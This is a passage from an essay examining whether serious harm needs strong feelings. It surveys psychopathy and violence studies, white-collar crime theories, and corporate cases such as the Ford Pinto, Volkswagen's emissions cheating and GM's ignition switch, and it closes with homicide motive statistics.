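The study gives good reason to doubt that callousness leads to instrumental violence, but only modest reason to think that impulsiveness does. The difference between .21 and .05 was not statistically significant. No PPI scale was significantly related to instrumental violence overall, so the finding depends on the PCL-R, whose Factor 2 counts past crimes.

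Callousness was more clearly related to the absence of one motive, as men with high scores on Factor 1 or Coldheartedness were less likely to have been violent out of fear. People sometimes attack because they are frightened, so a fearless man lacks one motive for violence as well as one restraint on it. However, hardly any of the men had fought mainly out of fear, so this result depends on a small number of cases.

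The ratings also complicate the case against the hostility claim. The more instrumental a man's violence was, the less it tended to involve anger (r = −.32) and the more it tended to involve material gain (r = .61). But it was also more likely to involve a desire to dominate or humiliate the victim (r = .34), which the hostility claim covers. A prisoner who calmly beats up a newcomer to show who is in charge fits the claim, but one who does it to steal the newcomer's tobacco doesn't.

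### Who was violent next

Camp and colleagues then followed the men to see who would be violent. The correlations below relate the men's earlier scores to three later outcomes. The 90-day measure covers injuries, sexual assaults and the use of weapons, including threats. The prison reports also include verbal aggression.

| Scale | Serious violence within 90 days | Prison reports of aggression over a year | Arrest for violence in the year after release |
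|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R Factor 1 | .14 | .00 | .09 |
| PCL-R Factor 2 | .12 | .09 | .19 |
| PPI Fearless Dominance | .17 | −.02 | .13 |
| PPI Impulsive Antisociality | .24 | .11 | .29 |
| PPI Coldheartedness | .00 | −.01 | −.14 |

Impulsive Antisociality did best on all three. Fearless Dominance was significantly related to serious violence within 90 days, but it added nothing significant once the researchers accounted for Impulsive Antisociality. Coldheartedness had no predictive value. A randomly chosen man who went on to commit serious violence had a 76% chance of scoring higher on Impulsive Antisociality than a randomly chosen man who didn't. For Coldheartedness, the chance was 51%, no better than a coin toss.

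The PCL-R also did badly. The researchers tested seven of its scores against three outcomes, and only one of the 21 results was significant, about as many as we would expect by chance.

But only about 14 of the 158 men committed serious violence within 90 days. The analysis of arrests could include only 47 men, about ten of whom were arrested for violence. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect of coldness.

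### Cold people and quarrels

Small studies have also produced conflicting results. In 1996, the psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues compared instrumental and reactive offenders in two samples. In one sample, the two groups differed on Factor 2 but not Factor 1. In the other, they differed on both, and more on Factor 1.

Reidy and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that psychopathy is clearly related to instrumental aggression but not reliably to reactive aggression. They suggest that callousness might protect against reactive aggression, because someone who feels little fear or anger should be harder to provoke. In one of their examples, a small group of psychopathic offenders played a laboratory game in which they could punish an opponent who provoked them more and more. Those with higher Factor 1 scores retaliated much less (r = −.67). But when members of the public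 played a similar game, those who rated themselves high on similar traits retaliated more.

In an earlier experiment, Reidy and other colleagues had male college students play a version in which they could give an opponent electric shocks. Some students had no reason to give shocks except provocation. Others gained a dollar for each round they won and lost a dollar for each round they lost, and the researchers told them that shocks could distract the opponent. Students with more psychopathic traits gave stronger shocks in both conditions, and the callous and manipulative traits accounted for the result. In later experiments, those traits predicted aggression even without provocation or reward.

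This is some of the better evidence that coldness matters in itself, because the experimenters controlled what the students had to gain. But a student who gives a shock in a psychology experiment may assume that nobody will really be harmed, so it is hard to know whether he would attack someone outside the laboratory.

Blais, Solodukhin and Forth (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis Exploring the Relationship Between Psychopathy and Instrumental Versus Reactive Violence*, combined 53 studies with 8,753 participants. They found that psychopathy was moderately related to both instrumental and reactive violence, and found no support for the view that it is more closely related to the instrumental kind. This is better evidence than Reidy and colleagues had, because a pooled estimate is less sensitive to the quirks of a few small studies. It suggests that psychopathic people also get into more quarrels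 than others, which fits the tantrums in Cleckley's and Hare's case studies.

Blais and colleagues also found some evidence that the interpersonal facet is more important for instrumental violence and Factor 2 for reactive violence. The lifestyle facet was related to both. But someone with interpersonal traits such as charm and manipulativeness can also have strong feelings. So even when Factor 1 is related to instrumental violence, the explanation may be manipulativeness rather than coldness.

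Some studies do find that the affective facet is related to aggression. PsyPost's *New research connects different aspects of psychopathy to specific types of aggression* reports findings by the psychologist Edelyn Verona, supported by a meta-analysis. Impulsive traits were related to physical, verbal and indirect aggression, while a lack of empathy was related mainly to the physical and verbal kinds. Verona thinks callousness may be particularly relevant to the more injurious forms.

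In *The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence*, Thomson, Kjaervik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 458 adults with gunshot, stab or assault wounds at a Virginia trauma centre. About 20% reported reactive gun violence, such as shooting at someone who had teased them, and 11% reported proactive gun violence, such as using a gun to take things. With the other facets of psychopathy held constant, affective traits were related to reactive gun violence and antisocial traits to proactive gun violence. The researchers had expected people with affective traits to report more proactive gun violence.

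If that is right, indifference to other people makes someone more likely to shoot in a quarrel, which doesn't fit the popular image of a cold-blooded killer. Weak emotional restraint could explain this, but the survey can't establish it because it relied on self-reports and the facets overlapped so much that it is doubtful they can be separated. The affective scale also includes questions about enjoying watching fights and violent films, which is another case of criterion contamination.

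### Does coldness multiply other risks?

Studies that look at one trait at a time may miss the danger of certain combinations. Weak guilt and pity might matter little on their own but a great deal in someone who is often angry or tempted to rob people. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning the effect of one trait depends on the level of another.

Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2010), in *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact with antisocial behavior...?*, pooled 32 results from 10,555 people to test whether the two factors of psychopathy interact to predict violence. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits, including coldness, and Factor 2 covers antisocial behavior and impulsivity. With the other factor taken into account, the effect (*d*, the difference between groups in standard deviations) was .40 for Factor 2 and .11 for Factor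 1. The interaction effect was .00.

Converting *d* to *r* makes these effects comparable with the correlations above. For two groups of equal size, the formula is *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), which gives an *r* of about .20 for Factor 2 and .05 for Factor 1. So callous and manipulative traits seem to add a very small amount of risk, and they don't make an impulsive person's risk grow any faster than it would otherwise.

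This is a real difficulty for the idea that weak emotional restraint explains psychopathic violence, but there are two reasons not to treat it as a refutation. Factor 2 is a poor measure of how much someone wants to hurt or rob people, because it also measures impulsiveness, which is itself a failure of restraint. Factor 1 isn't a clean measure of missing guilt or pity, because it mixes coldness with charm and grandiosity.

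### What an r of .28 means

The broadest estimate comes from *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review (a review of reviews) by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo. It combined 17 results from ten meta-analyses, covering about 77,000 people. The overall correlation between psychopathy and dangerousness was .284 (95% confidence interval .233 to .336).

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. Here that is .284 × .284 = .081, or about 8%. If you predicted how dangerous people are from their psychopathy scores, your squared errors would be about 8% smaller than if you guessed the average for everyone. The other 92% of the variance reflects everything else, including age, alcohol, poverty, who else was present, and measurement error.

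The correlation of .284 between psychopathy scores and violence is larger than it may sound. Suppose that half of a group of 200 people have high psychopathy scores, and that 100 of the 200 become violent. With that correlation, about 64 of the high scorers would become violent, compared with 36 of the low scorers. Gillespie and colleagues call the relation meaningful, and by the benchmarks they use, .20 is a medium effect and .30 a large one. They note that criminal history predicts violence and reoffending about as well, with correlations of .20 to .30. Tools designed to assess risk do slightly better.

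The estimate is for "dangerousness", which includes non-violent reoffending and aggression in laboratory games as well as assaults. The correlation was .335 for questionnaires but only .210 (about 4% of the variance) for clinical ratings such as the PCL-R. The questionnaire figure may be inflated, because when people report both their personality and their aggression, the same habits of answering can affect both. Gillespie and colleagues also rated 21 of the 33 reviews they found as low in quality, although leaving out the low-quality results hardly changed the estimate.

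It's also unclear whether psychopathic tendencies cause antisocial behaviour or result from it. Children with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to have severe and lasting behaviour problems later, even compared with children whose earlier problems were just as bad. But in another long-term study, changes in antisocial behaviour seemed to lead to psychopathic tendencies more than the other way round. One possible reason is that a boy who spends his teens fighting gets used to other people's pain.

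The 8% is for psychopathy as a whole, and the total score usually includes impulsiveness and often a criminal record. Gillespie and colleagues wanted to analyse the PCL-R factors separately, but too few reviews reported them consistently. Given what Kennealy and colleagues found, coldness alone probably accounts for much less than 8%.

This is evidence against Kant's view that coolness makes a scoundrel far more dangerous, at least as a generalisation about violent offenders. It is stronger evidence against the idea that lack of emotion alone makes a person dangerous. Reidy and colleagues suggest that emotional deficits without the other psychopathic traits might help someone succeed as a surgeon or a soldier.

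However, much of this research compares offenders with other offenders. People whom guilt or pity stopped from attacking anyone are mostly not in prison, so they are missing from the comparison. Guilt and pity could therefore prevent much violence in the general population while doing little to explain which prisoners are the most violent. Violence is also only one way to do serious harm, and an impulsive man who keeps getting arrested would struggle to do the kinds that require years of patience and a good reputation.

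## Do fraud and corporate harm need strong feelings?

Fraud often takes years of patience and a good reputation. Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, paid earlier investors with money from later ones and sent his clients statements of trades he had never made. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the statements added up to nearly $65 billion, most of which had never existed. A French fund manager who had invested more than a billion dollars of other people's money with Madoff killed himself within two weeks of the collapse.

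Most frauds can be explained without hatred. Madoff's victims included his friends, and an accountant who inflates a company's profits usually has nothing against its shareholders. Fraud is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that serious harm requires hostility than against the claim that it requires emotional motivation, because fear seems to drive much of it. The guilt or pity that might have prevented the fraud often doesn't arise.

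### Respectable criminals

The sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the idea of white-collar crime in a 1939 lecture. According to the encyclopedia article *Crime* (2001), he later defined it as crime that a respectable person of high social status commits in the course of their work. Scholars have argued about the definition ever since.

Sutherland (1940), in *White-Collar Criminality*, argued that criminologists blamed crime mostly on poverty, or on psychopathic conditions they associated with poverty, because they had studied the wrong people. Fewer than 2% of those sent to prison each year were upper-class, but that was partly because civil courts and commissions handled most offences by businessmen. These offences often involved far larger sums than ordinary theft. One officer of a grocery chain embezzled $600,000 in a year, six times what the chain lost in 500 burglaries and robberies.

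Sutherland thought people learn crime from associates who already practise it, a process he called *differential association*. For example, a graduate with some idealism might take a job at a firm where everyone pays bribes. He learns whom to pay and what to call the payments, and he seldom meets anyone in the trade who objects. Even if he has doubts, he sees that competitors who pay bribes are winning the contracts.

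This account doesn't require strong feelings, since an ordinary wish to keep one's job would be enough. But Sutherland offered his examples as illustrations rather than proof, and he said that very few white-collar criminals were psychopathic without having tested any of them. His theory also doesn't explain why one new employee pays the bribes and another resigns.

### A problem to keep secret

Sutherland's student Donald Cressey interviewed more than 120 imprisoned embezzlers to find out what their cases had in common. AGA's *The Fraud Triangle* quotes his answer, which has three parts:

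1. The person has a financial problem that they feel unable to share with anyone.
2. They realise that they can solve it secretly by abusing a position of trust.
3. They find a way of describing this to themselves that lets them go on thinking of themselves as trustworthy.

Suppose a bookkeeper has gambled away his savings. He might ask for a loan if he could tell his wife or his employer, but he is too ashamed, so he takes the money from the firm. He steals because of shame, and by calling it borrowing he avoids the guilt that might have stopped him.

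Auditors now learn a simplified version, the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. Tickner and Button (2021), in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey’s Fraud Triangle*, argue that many academics have misunderstood Cressey's role in creating it, and that an earlier researcher, Riemer, influenced his thinking.

A more serious problem with Cressey's evidence is that he interviewed only embezzlers who had been caught, and prisoners may prefer to remember stealing out of desperation over a secret problem rather than from a wish for luxuries. Many people with shameful debts and access to their employer's money never steal, and Cressey had no comparison group of such people.

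### Excuses made in advance

Cressey's third condition resembles the theory of juvenile delinquency that Sykes and Matza (1957) proposed in *Techniques of Neutralization*. They argued that young offenders mostly accept society's rules but learn excuses for breaking them. They thought these excuses often come before the offence, rather than afterwards as people usually assume, and make it possible by neutralising guilt before it can restrain the offender.

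They listed five techniques. The examples here are what a dishonest executive might tell himself.

| Technique | An executive's version |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | "The auditors approved it." |
| Denying injury | "We'll make the money back next quarter, so nobody loses." |
| Denying the victim | "Those customers would have cheated us if they could." |
| Condemning the condemners | "The regulators only want headlines." |
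| Appealing to higher loyalties | "I did it to save people's jobs." |

Someone who felt no guilt would need such excuses only to persuade other people. The offenders Sykes and Matza describe are therefore almost the opposite of Cleckley's psychopath. Many of them feel guilt or shame, admire honest people and refuse to steal from their friends. If the theory is right, a person can have a normal capacity for guilt and still do harm, because the guilt doesn't arise in time to stop them. It is hard to show that the excuse came before the crime, since researchers usually hear it after the arrest.

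Sykes and Matza also noticed that offenders are less aware of a victim who is absent, unknown or a vague abstraction. That describes most people who lose money when a company falsifies its accounts.

### Executives who never thought about the victims

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School spent years corresponding with nearly 50 prominent white-collar criminals. He told ProMarket that white-collar crime is a failure of intuition, not of reasoning. One chapter of his book, *Why they do it*, is titled "I never once thought of the costs versus rewards". Economists, by contrast, often treat crime as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

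The executives were not thinking much about other people either. Ethics Unwrapped's *Why They Do It* quotes Soltes's conclusion that they "never even stopped to consider" that they might devastate real people, rather than recognising the harm and deciding not to care. Harvard Magazine's *What leads executives to break the law?* (2016) gives the example of backdating a sale from a Monday to the previous Friday, which takes a moment and hurts nobody present. Eight people at the software company Computer Associates went to jail for it.

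Soltes told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Eugene Soltes on Why They Do It*, that he wouldn't worry about any of these people stealing his wallet, because they would see his reaction and their intuition would stop them. Yet some of them had taken far more from strangers' retirement accounts. He thinks people have to *feel* that something is wrong, not just know it. This fits Blair's theory that a victim's visible distress interrupts an attack.

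Soltes was surprised by how few of the executives felt remorse. In an interview with Parloff (2016), *A Harvard Professor Studied Infamous White-Collar Criminals. Here's What He Learned*, he suggested that people find it hard to feel deep remorse for harming someone they have never seen. He did not apply this explanation to Madoff, who knew many of his victims well and whom he considers less empathetic.

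A convicted executive has good reason to say he never thought about the victims, because that sounds better than admitting he thought about them and went ahead. Distance from the victims can't by itself explain who commits fraud, since honest executives are also distant from their shareholders. But it may explain why so little restrains an executive who already has a motive.

The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick call the underlying process *ethical fading*, in which a person stops noticing the moral side of a decision while attending to something else. In their 1999 experiment, participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to reduce its pollution. Some faced a small penalty for breaking the agreement, with a low chance of being caught, while others faced no penalty. Those facing the penalty broke the agreement more often and were more likely to see the choice as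 a business decision than an ethical one, although the pollution was equally bad for the neighbours in both cases. The participants knew that the factories were imaginary, but they weren't making up excuses to give a judge.

### Are white-collar offenders unusually cold?

If Soltes is right, most white-collar offenders should have fairly ordinary emotions. Researchers have tested some of them, but seldom the kind he interviewed.

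In 2012, Adrian Raine and his colleagues compared 21 people who had committed white-collar crimes with 21 offenders who hadn't. They matched the groups for age, sex, ethnicity and general level of offending. The white-collar group did better on tests of executive function, which covers planning and switching strategies, and their skin responses suggested that they paid more attention to their surroundings. They also had thicker cortex in several regions, including the ventromedial region that surgeons had damaged in Elliot.

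These results give no sign of an emotional deficit, but they don't show that the white-collar group had strong feelings either, because cortical thickness doesn't measure feeling. The group also weren't typical business leaders. Their average age was about 30, according to *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence*. *Increased Frontal Lobe Volume as a Neural Correlate of Gray-Collar Offending* cites the study among others suggesting that some white-collar offenders are middle-class or lower and also commit ordinary crimes.

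Ragatz, Fremouw and Baker (2012), in *The Psychological Profile of White-collar Offenders*, gave questionnaires to 213 federal prisoners. Of these, 39 had committed only white-collar crimes, 88 both white-collar and other crimes, and 86 only other crimes, mostly involving drugs. On a revised version of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, both white-collar groups were more confident of their power to influence people than the non-white-collar group was. The group with mixed records was also more self-centred and ruthless than the non-white-collar group. But the three groups did not differ significantly on Coldheartedness or total psychopathy.

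The white-collar prisoners seem to have been more persuasive than drug offenders but not colder. All the prisoners had applied for a drug treatment programme that could shorten their sentences, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their problems. The comparison also can't show whether white-collar offenders are colder than people who obey the law.

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), a much-quoted study, examined 203 managers and professionals from seven American companies, none of them known criminals. Babiak rated them on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist. Their average score was 3.6 out of 40, compared with about 22 for male offenders, and 80% scored between 0 and 3. But eight people, or 3.9%, scored 30 or more. Babiak and colleagues then converted the scores to those of a shorter checklist and found that 3% of the managers were above the equivalent cut-off, compared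 with 0.2% of a community sample.

Eight people is not many. Babiak, who was a consultant to the companies, did all the ratings, and the companies had picked the participants for management training. Scores were unrelated to rank (*r* = .02), although the British Psychological Society, which calls the evidence on psychopathy in business tentative, describes the study as finding that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. Colleagues thought high scorers were good communicators but very poor team players (*r* = −.71), and high scorers had worse performance appraisals (*r* = −.41). The study didn't measure whether anyone had broken the law.

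### The fear of losing it all

Many people who commit fraud are far from calm. In the early 1990s, the sociologist Stanton Wheeler suggested that some white-collar offenders act out of a "fear of falling": they want to keep the house, title and respect they already have more than they want to get richer. Madoff told the court in 2009 that he had felt compelled to meet his clients' expectations, whatever it took, and had believed that the scheme would soon end. He had an obvious interest in describing it that way, but it is hard to end a fraud when doing so means confessing to it.

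Lower-level employees have similar worries. *A Case Control Study* describes earlier research on embezzlers, most of whom held entry-level jobs and said they stole because of personal debt. Ethical Systems' *Never Black and White* mentions the pressure executives feel to keep up the share price and look like strong leaders. Ragatz and colleagues cite a finding that white-collar offenders with neurotic personalities, who tend to be anxious and easily upset, were more likely to reoffend. Some of these people would not have offended if they had not been afraid.

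Fear of losing business can also lead to deaths. In 2008 and 2009, contaminated products from the Peanut Corporation of America gave more than 700 Americans salmonella, and nine of them died. The company had shipped some products with false certificates of safety. When an employee told the owner, Stewart Parnell, that test results for one batch weren't ready, he wrote back, "just ship it", and said that he couldn't afford to lose another customer. A judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

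Parnell doesn't seem to have wanted anybody to get ill. His customers' deaths were a side effect of trying to keep his company going. To weaken the claim that serious harm requires emotional motivation, we would want a case where the decision that led to the deaths was close to routine.

### The Pinto files

Dennis Gioia had protested against the Vietnam War as a student and hoped to make a big company behave better from the inside. He joined Ford in 1972 and soon became its recall coordinator. He managed about a hundred recalls while also watching for new problems, so he learned to look for either a large number of similar failures or a failure with an obvious cause, such as a part that kept breaking.

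Some of the reports Gioia received were about the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, even at fairly low speed. There were only a few, and at first the cause was unclear. Then he saw a burnt-out Pinto at a company depot. He was upset enough to bring the case to his colleagues, but he joined them in voting against recommending a recall.

Gioia later became a professor of management, and in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992) he explained this with what psychologists call *scripts*, the routines people learn for familiar situations. His script for recalls covered what to look for and what to do next, but it didn't include asking whether it was right to leave the cars on the road. He drove a Pinto himself and later sold it to his sister, so he can hardly have thought it was very dangerous.

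Seeing the burnt car gave Gioia the kind of feeling that might have restrained the company, and he did act on it. But the feeling didn't last through a meeting where people discussed failure rates. He is honest about his own part, though he wrote his account nearly twenty years later and it covers only the recall decisions. The people who designed the car had seen its fuel system fail in crash tests and could have protected it better for a few dollars a car.

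The popular story of the Ford Pinto is one of cold calculation. In 1977, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that Ford had worked out that letting people burn would cost less than fixing the car. Its evidence was a memo by two Ford analysts, who valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each, for a total of about $49.5 million. Fitting a safety device to 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost about $137 million.

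The arithmetic is real, but Ford sent the memo to the federal safety regulator in 1973 to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers, not to decide whether to fix the Pinto. The figures covered cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, and the regulator had supplied the value placed on a death. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He also found that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars, though worse in the kind of fire that made it notorious. *Mother Jones* put the deaths at 500 or more, while the regulator knew of 27 when Ford recalled the car in 1978.

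Without the memo, the case is a weaker example of executives coolly trading lives for money but a better example of harm without strong feelings. Executives who knowingly made that trade would at least have thought about people burning, while Gioia's colleagues may have thought mainly about whether the file met the criteria.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen deliberately deceived regulators. In 2006, its engineers realised that they couldn't make a diesel engine that would meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still appeal to customers, so they wrote software that detected official tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The company sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide, nearly half a million of them in the United States, before American regulators exposed it in September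 2015.

Nitrogen oxides form fine particles and ozone, which contribute to heart and lung disease. To estimate the deaths, researchers multiply the extra pollution per kilometre by the distance the cars travelled, model where the pollution went, and apply the known effect of pollution on death rates. Steven Barrett and colleagues (2015) used this method to estimate that the extra emissions in the United States from 2008 to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe from the group's cars sold in Germany over the same years.

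The American figure is about one death for every 8,000 cars. No doctor could say which patients the cars had killed, so nobody at Volkswagen could have identified a victim even if they had looked.

Fear and ambition probably explain much of the cheating, though. Former employees said people at the company were afraid to tell their superiors that something couldn't be done, and its leaders badly wanted it to become the world's largest carmaker. But neither feeling was directed at the people who breathed the air, and as far as anyone knows, the engineers would have been delighted if a legal engine had worked.

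### Can a company be the one that does harm?

A company has no feelings of its own. If a company can be an agent, it might be one that does serious harm without feeling anything.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations really are agents. Their conditions for being an agent of any kind are roughly these:

1. It has states that represent how things are.
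2. It has states that specify how things should be.
3. It can act to bring the world into line with those specifications when the two don't match.

This is close to Smith's account of belief and desire, and it doesn't mention feeling. Volkswagen seems to qualify, because it had test results and sales targets and changed its methods when something got in the way. When the cheating software kept some cars in test mode on the road, which wore out their parts, engineers made it better at recognising a test. The company then installed the new version in customers' cars and told them it would make the cars run better.

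List and Pettit argue that a group's decisions can differ from what its members think, which would mean that "Volkswagen" is not just shorthand for its employees. For example, a company might make a heater with a dangerous fault. Its policy is to keep selling a faulty product only if the fault is rare, a warning label will prevent accidents and no safer part is available. Three directors vote on each point.

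| | Is the fault rare? | Will a label prevent accidents? | Is there no safer part? | Keep selling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so under the policy the company keeps selling the heater. But each director thinks a different condition has failed and would stop the sales if asked directly. If the heater then kills a family, the deaths result from a decision that every director believed was wrong.

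A defender of the feeling claim can say that a company has feelings through its staff. The philosopher Stephanie Collins develops a version of this view in *I, Volkswagen* (2022). She argues that nobody blames a robot because blame requires its target to have a kind of moral self-awareness. A company can have this, she argues, because its members are part of it and their awareness can count as its own. If so, Volkswagen felt fear and ambition through the people who worked there.

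That may be right about blame, but it explains the harm better in Volkswagen's case than in the heater case, because Volkswagen's engineers at least wanted to pass the test. None of the directors had a feeling in favour of selling the heater. They presumably cared about something, since they came to the meeting, but a clerk who had never met them could have reached the same result by counting their answers.

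Real directors would probably notice what had happened and change the policy. Noticing is much harder when the answers come from different departments over several years, as they did at General Motors. From the early 2000s, the company fitted some small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could switch off the engine while the car was moving. Engineers classed this as an inconvenience because they thought a driver could still steer a stalled car to the roadside. They didn't realise that turning the switch also disabled the airbags. Other employees investigated why airbags had failed in fatal crashes, but for years they didn't connect the failures with the switch. A Wisconsin police officer made the connection in a 2007 crash report, and the company had a copy in its files.

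General Motors began to recall the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom the company hired to investigate, described committees that considered the problem and passed it on, and managers who nodded at a plan and then did nothing. One engineer had approved the switch knowing that it didn't meet the specification, and he later changed the part without changing its number, which made the fault harder to trace. But there is no sign that he or anyone else wanted drivers to die. This differs from bureaucratic killing, where officials may feel little but usually serve someone who wants the victims dead.

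The borrowed-feelings objection is right that General Motors depended on its staff's feelings. Without any, they would probably not have turned up for work. But the same people, with much the same pride, boredom and worries about their budgets, also made safe cars, so their feelings do little to explain why this switch stayed in these cars for a decade. The way the company divided up the work and the information explains more.

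## How much serious harm comes from anger, hatred and moral conviction?

In countries that keep good records, far more killings start with a quarrel than with a robbery, and many people who took part in massacres believed they were doing right. Defenders of the hostility claim could fairly reply that the examples of cold harm so far, such as the poisoned aunts and the faulty ignition switches, are exceptions to how people usually come to hurt each other.

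### Gain, wounded pride, ideals and cruelty

In his book *Evil* (1997), the psychologist Roy Baumeister gives four main reasons for acts that other people see as evil. The National Criminal Justice Reference Service's summary of the book lists them as material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and sadistic pleasure.

Threatened egotism is the least familiar of these. Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996) reviewed the evidence in *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression* and concluded that violence most often comes from people who think highly of themselves and meet someone who disputes it. Psychologists had often blamed low self-esteem instead. By getting angry with the other person, people whose self-image is challenged avoid thinking less of themselves. The robber who shot a cashier for saying he couldn't feed his children fits this description. The three psychologists thought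 that only a minority of violence is a rational attempt to gain or protect material rewards.

Wounded pride, sadism and the pleasure some fighters take in their enemies' suffering all fit the hostility claim. Idealism fits it only sometimes. A terrorist may hate the people he bombs, but an inquisitor could believe he was saving a heretic's soul.

Baumeister also helps to explain why the hostility claim seems so obvious. A victim usually loses far more than the offender gains, as when a burglar sells a widow's wedding ring for £20. The victim may therefore conclude that the offender wanted to cause the harm. Baumeister thought this was often a mistake, and that sadism was the rarest of his four causes.

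### Violence that seems right

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that "most violence is morally motivated". They think that someone who attacks another person usually feels, at that moment, that the victim deserves it or that a relationship requires it, and isn't just making excuses afterwards. For example, a man who kills his sister for disgracing the family may think he is doing a painful duty.

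Fiske and Rai say their thesis would be false if psychopathic people, whom they assume rarely act from moral motives, committed most violence. But in their closing chapter, *The dénouement*, they concede that there is "no way to quantify the proportion" of violence that is morally motivated. They compare their theory to Newton's laws, which are useful even though Newton never showed what proportion of motion they explain. The comparison doesn't help them much, because their thesis that *most* violence is morally motivated is a claim about a proportion.

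The theory is also very flexible. According to the review in Times Higher Education, Fiske and Rai think a man who fires a gun during a bank robbery probably wants to raise his standing among his peers or get even with rivals, because robbery is such an inefficient way to pay the rent. That may well be true of some robbers, but if a bank robbery can count as moral violence, it is hard to say what would not. In *The prevailing wisdom*, Fiske and Rai acknowledge that people usually have several motives at once, so the same robbery could support both their theory and one based on greed.

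Even if the thesis is right, violence done for moral reasons need not be hostile. A father who beats his son for lying may love him and hate doing it. The thesis better supports the view that feelings commonly drive people to do harm than the view that those feelings must be hatred or anger.

### Breaking a stranger's thumb

People often explain atrocities by *dehumanisation*, the failure to see victims as fully human. The usual theory is that it removes the sympathy that would otherwise hold the attacker back. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham argued in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017) that this should apply only when the attacker harms the victim to get something else, such as money. In their view, an attacker who wants to punish needs a victim who can suffer, understand why and deserve the blame.

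Five online experiments with Americans tested this. They measured dehumanisation by asking participants how capable someone was of planning, feeling pain, and having emotions such as love and anger.

In the first two experiments, participants said how much they approved of harmful practices. In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to break a man's thumb. Some read about John, who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure, while others read only about "a man". In the last two, some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because the stranger was evil and enjoyed making people suffer. They then rated his humanity from 1 to 5, as did other participants who hadn't imagined hurting him.

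| Experiment | Harm for gain | Harm for moral reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (187 people) | Those who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (*r* = −.39) | Seeing less humanity in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to approval of killing them (*r* = −.01) |
| 2 (101 people) | Those who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians approved more of drone strikes that killed them (*r* = −.34) | No significant relation for strikes on terrorists (*r* = .11) |
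| 3 (363 people) | For $2 million, willingness was 4.64 for "a man" and 3.90 for John | If he recruited women into prostitution, it was 4.04 for "a man" and 4.13 for John |
| 4 (352 people) | Imagining the pinprick lowered the stranger's humanity from 4.46 to 3.91 | Imagining it raised his humanity slightly, from 3.78 to 3.98, which could be chance |
| 5 (362 people, stranger asleep) | No significant change (2.85 and 2.99) | Imagining it raised his humanity from 2.98 to 3.60 |

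Rai and colleagues conclude that there are two routes to violence. In their account, dehumanisation makes it easier to harm people for gain because it weakens the emotions that restrain attackers, but it does not make anyone want to hurt people. Moral outrage does create that desire, which can be strong enough to overcome sympathy for a victim whom the attacker sees as fully human.

The experiments fit that account, but they were very different from real violence, since nobody hurt anyone and each participant earned 25 cents. Only the third experiment tests whether dehumanising a victim *causes* people to be more willing to hurt him, and its crucial result is weak. For the account to hold, the way the victim is described must have a larger effect on willingness to hurt him for money than on willingness to hurt him as punishment, but that difference was not significant at the usual threshold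 (*p* = .086). Calling somebody "a man" may also make him seem anonymous rather than less than human. However, the FORRT replication atlas lists one later replication, by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, as successful.

The result also depends on how researchers define dehumanisation. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013) asked whether criminals seemed like animals or machines. People who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards a criminal dehumanised him more, with correlations of .21 to .37. In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) combined studies of 128,022 people and found that openly calling a group less than human was associated with support for violence against it, even after accounting for dislike. They argue that this is compatible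 with moral violence, because a group that seems depraved and incapable of change may also seem to need destroying. Someone can presumably think this of people while knowing that they feel pain.

### What the police record

Official homicide figures are the closest we have to a count of motives. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports 522 victims in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. The police thought that 266 died because of a quarrel, a revenge attack or a loss of temper, and only 27 during a theft or another attempt at gain. In the United States, the FBI's *Reported Crimes in the Nation Quick Stats* (2025) lists arguments as the most common circumstance of homicide in 2024. An older Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) table, *Homicide trends in the U.S.*, allows a comparison with 1976.

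| | Quarrels, as a share of known circumstances | Theft or other serious crime, as a share of known circumstances | Circumstances unknown, as a share of all killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | 61% | 6% | 17% |
| United States, 2024 | 53% | 13.5% | 44% |
| United States, 1976 | 53% | 19% | 8% |

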